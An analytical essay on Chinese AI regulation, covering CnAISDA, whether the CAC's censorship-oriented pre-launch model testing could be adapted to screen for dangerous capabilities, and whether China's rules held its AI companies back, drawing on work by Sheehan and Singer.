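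Foreign institutions also encouraged the idea. After Britain and the United States created AI safety institutes in late 2023, several Chinese groups tried to become the national equivalent, which led to CnAISDA. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff or budget for it. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in its Chinese name. Its website seemed to exist only in English, so it was probably not built mainly to change Chinese rules.

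Zhuang and Sheehan report that by November 2026 some influential policy advisers were privately expressing growing concern about frontier risks and interest in slowing development. Most of the Chinese technical and policy community remained sceptical, doubting either Amodei's motives or whether a slowdown could work. Concern has spread from scientists to advisers and into official documents, but ministries have not yet imposed duties on developers in response.

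### Could a test built for censorship find a weapon?

China already makes companies test their models before launch. Officials designed the test to control speech, but that may not matter much, because they could keep the filing system and add questions about weapons or hacking. Companies already know the procedure, and the CAC can already keep a public service off the market.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes how Chinese regulators reused tools they had built for controlling information to regulate companion chatbots, the labeling of AI-made content and, increasingly, agents. He also thinks that years of designing tests and reviewing results have taught officials a good deal about the technology and made their enforcement more reasonable.

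Others argue that regulating speech and regulating dangerous abilities require different tests, officials and legal triggers. In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, Scott Singer says that OpenAI and Alibaba face quite different legal requirements for testing before release, and that China's requirements concentrate on information control and data protection.

Adding questions would not remove the difference, because a 90% pass mark is too loose for dangerous abilities. A model that writes a working cyberattack on one attempt in ten could pass, but an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰, if the attempts are independent). Evaluators testing for a dangerous ability need to know whether the model can succeed at all, so they give it tools, time and expert help.

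The examples of reuse are weaker evidence than they appear. Labels and companion chatbots both belong to the consumer market that the CAC already regulated, and the guidelines on agents are mostly non-binding. Officials did not extend the system to a model that is not offered to the public in any of these cases. As Sheehan anticipated in 2023, the CAC's leading position becomes harder to justify as regulation moves from online content to frontier research.

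Regulators' motives would matter most in a hard case, such as a model that answers every political question acceptably and could bring in large export earnings, but could also help an amateur make a pathogen. A regulator concerned about catastrophe would have reason to refuse it, while one concerned mainly with speech would not, even though both use the same filing process.

To cover internal models, China would need a legal trigger based on what a model can do or how much computing power was used to train it. The CAC probably could not create this trigger alone, because the Legislation Law limits what departmental rules can do. A statute or State Council regulation could create it, and could also add a power to halt training and a rule that one sufficiently dangerous result fails the model.

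The skills might be easier to find than the legal authority. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence already evaluate models, and Chinese testers have examined whether models could advise users on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues warn that the quality of such work is sometimes unclear. Sheehan suggested in 2024 that regulators could include these laboratories' evaluations in mandatory tests. The CAC would then need enough experts of its own to recognise a poor evaluation.

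American researchers have more experience with these methods, and Sheehan proposes limited exchanges on how to test for dangerous abilities. Such exchanges also carry a risk, because learning to test for an ability can bring a laboratory closer to building it. His rule of thumb is to share techniques that add much more safety than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

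### Did the rules hold Chinese companies back?

Trump delayed his 2026 AI order to protect America's lead over China. Sheehan (2026) responded in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that China had largely caught up during four years under the world's most extensive and burdensome AI rules.

The rules made some companies wait several months for approval, and led others to give up on generative AI and turn to industrial uses. When the Interim Measures took effect in 2023, China's best models were far behind American ones and seemed likely to fall further back. But Chinese companies began to produce models that rivalled American ones in ability and surpassed them in efficiency, and in early 2025 DeepSeek's success wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology shares.

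Sheehan does not think regulation caused this either. In his view, talent, capital and computing power matter far more than policy, and by mid-2026 greater capital and computing power had helped American companies regain some of their lead. But he thinks China's quick, narrow rules kept the burden of regulation low, partly because they left many details to standards that companies helped draft. He concludes that regulation and competition are compatible, but that the United States should not simply copy China.

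His own description of the rules suggests an objection, because their main aim was to control models "used by the public" and they therefore affected services more than research. A laboratory could train any model and file only when it wanted to launch a product in China. Companies that published their weights could also win users and a reputation abroad without waiting for the CAC to approve a chatbot. On this reading, China's record shows that companies can survive an inspection before launch, but not what would happen if the government restricted research.

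The objection is mostly right, but the rules reach further into development than it implies. A company that intends to launch a public chatbot has to vet its training data long before the model is finished. Nobody can know how quickly Chinese companies would have advanced without the rules. They might have caught up sooner, particularly since companies that are behind can learn from the leaders' published work.

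China's experience is therefore most relevant to rules that resemble its own, such as a requirement to test a model before selling it. Trump's voluntary programme is less demanding than that, so Sheehan's argument is a strong reply to the claim that it would hand China the lead. The argument applies much less to the slowdown Amodei proposed, because no Chinese rule has ever required a laboratory to train its next model more slowly.
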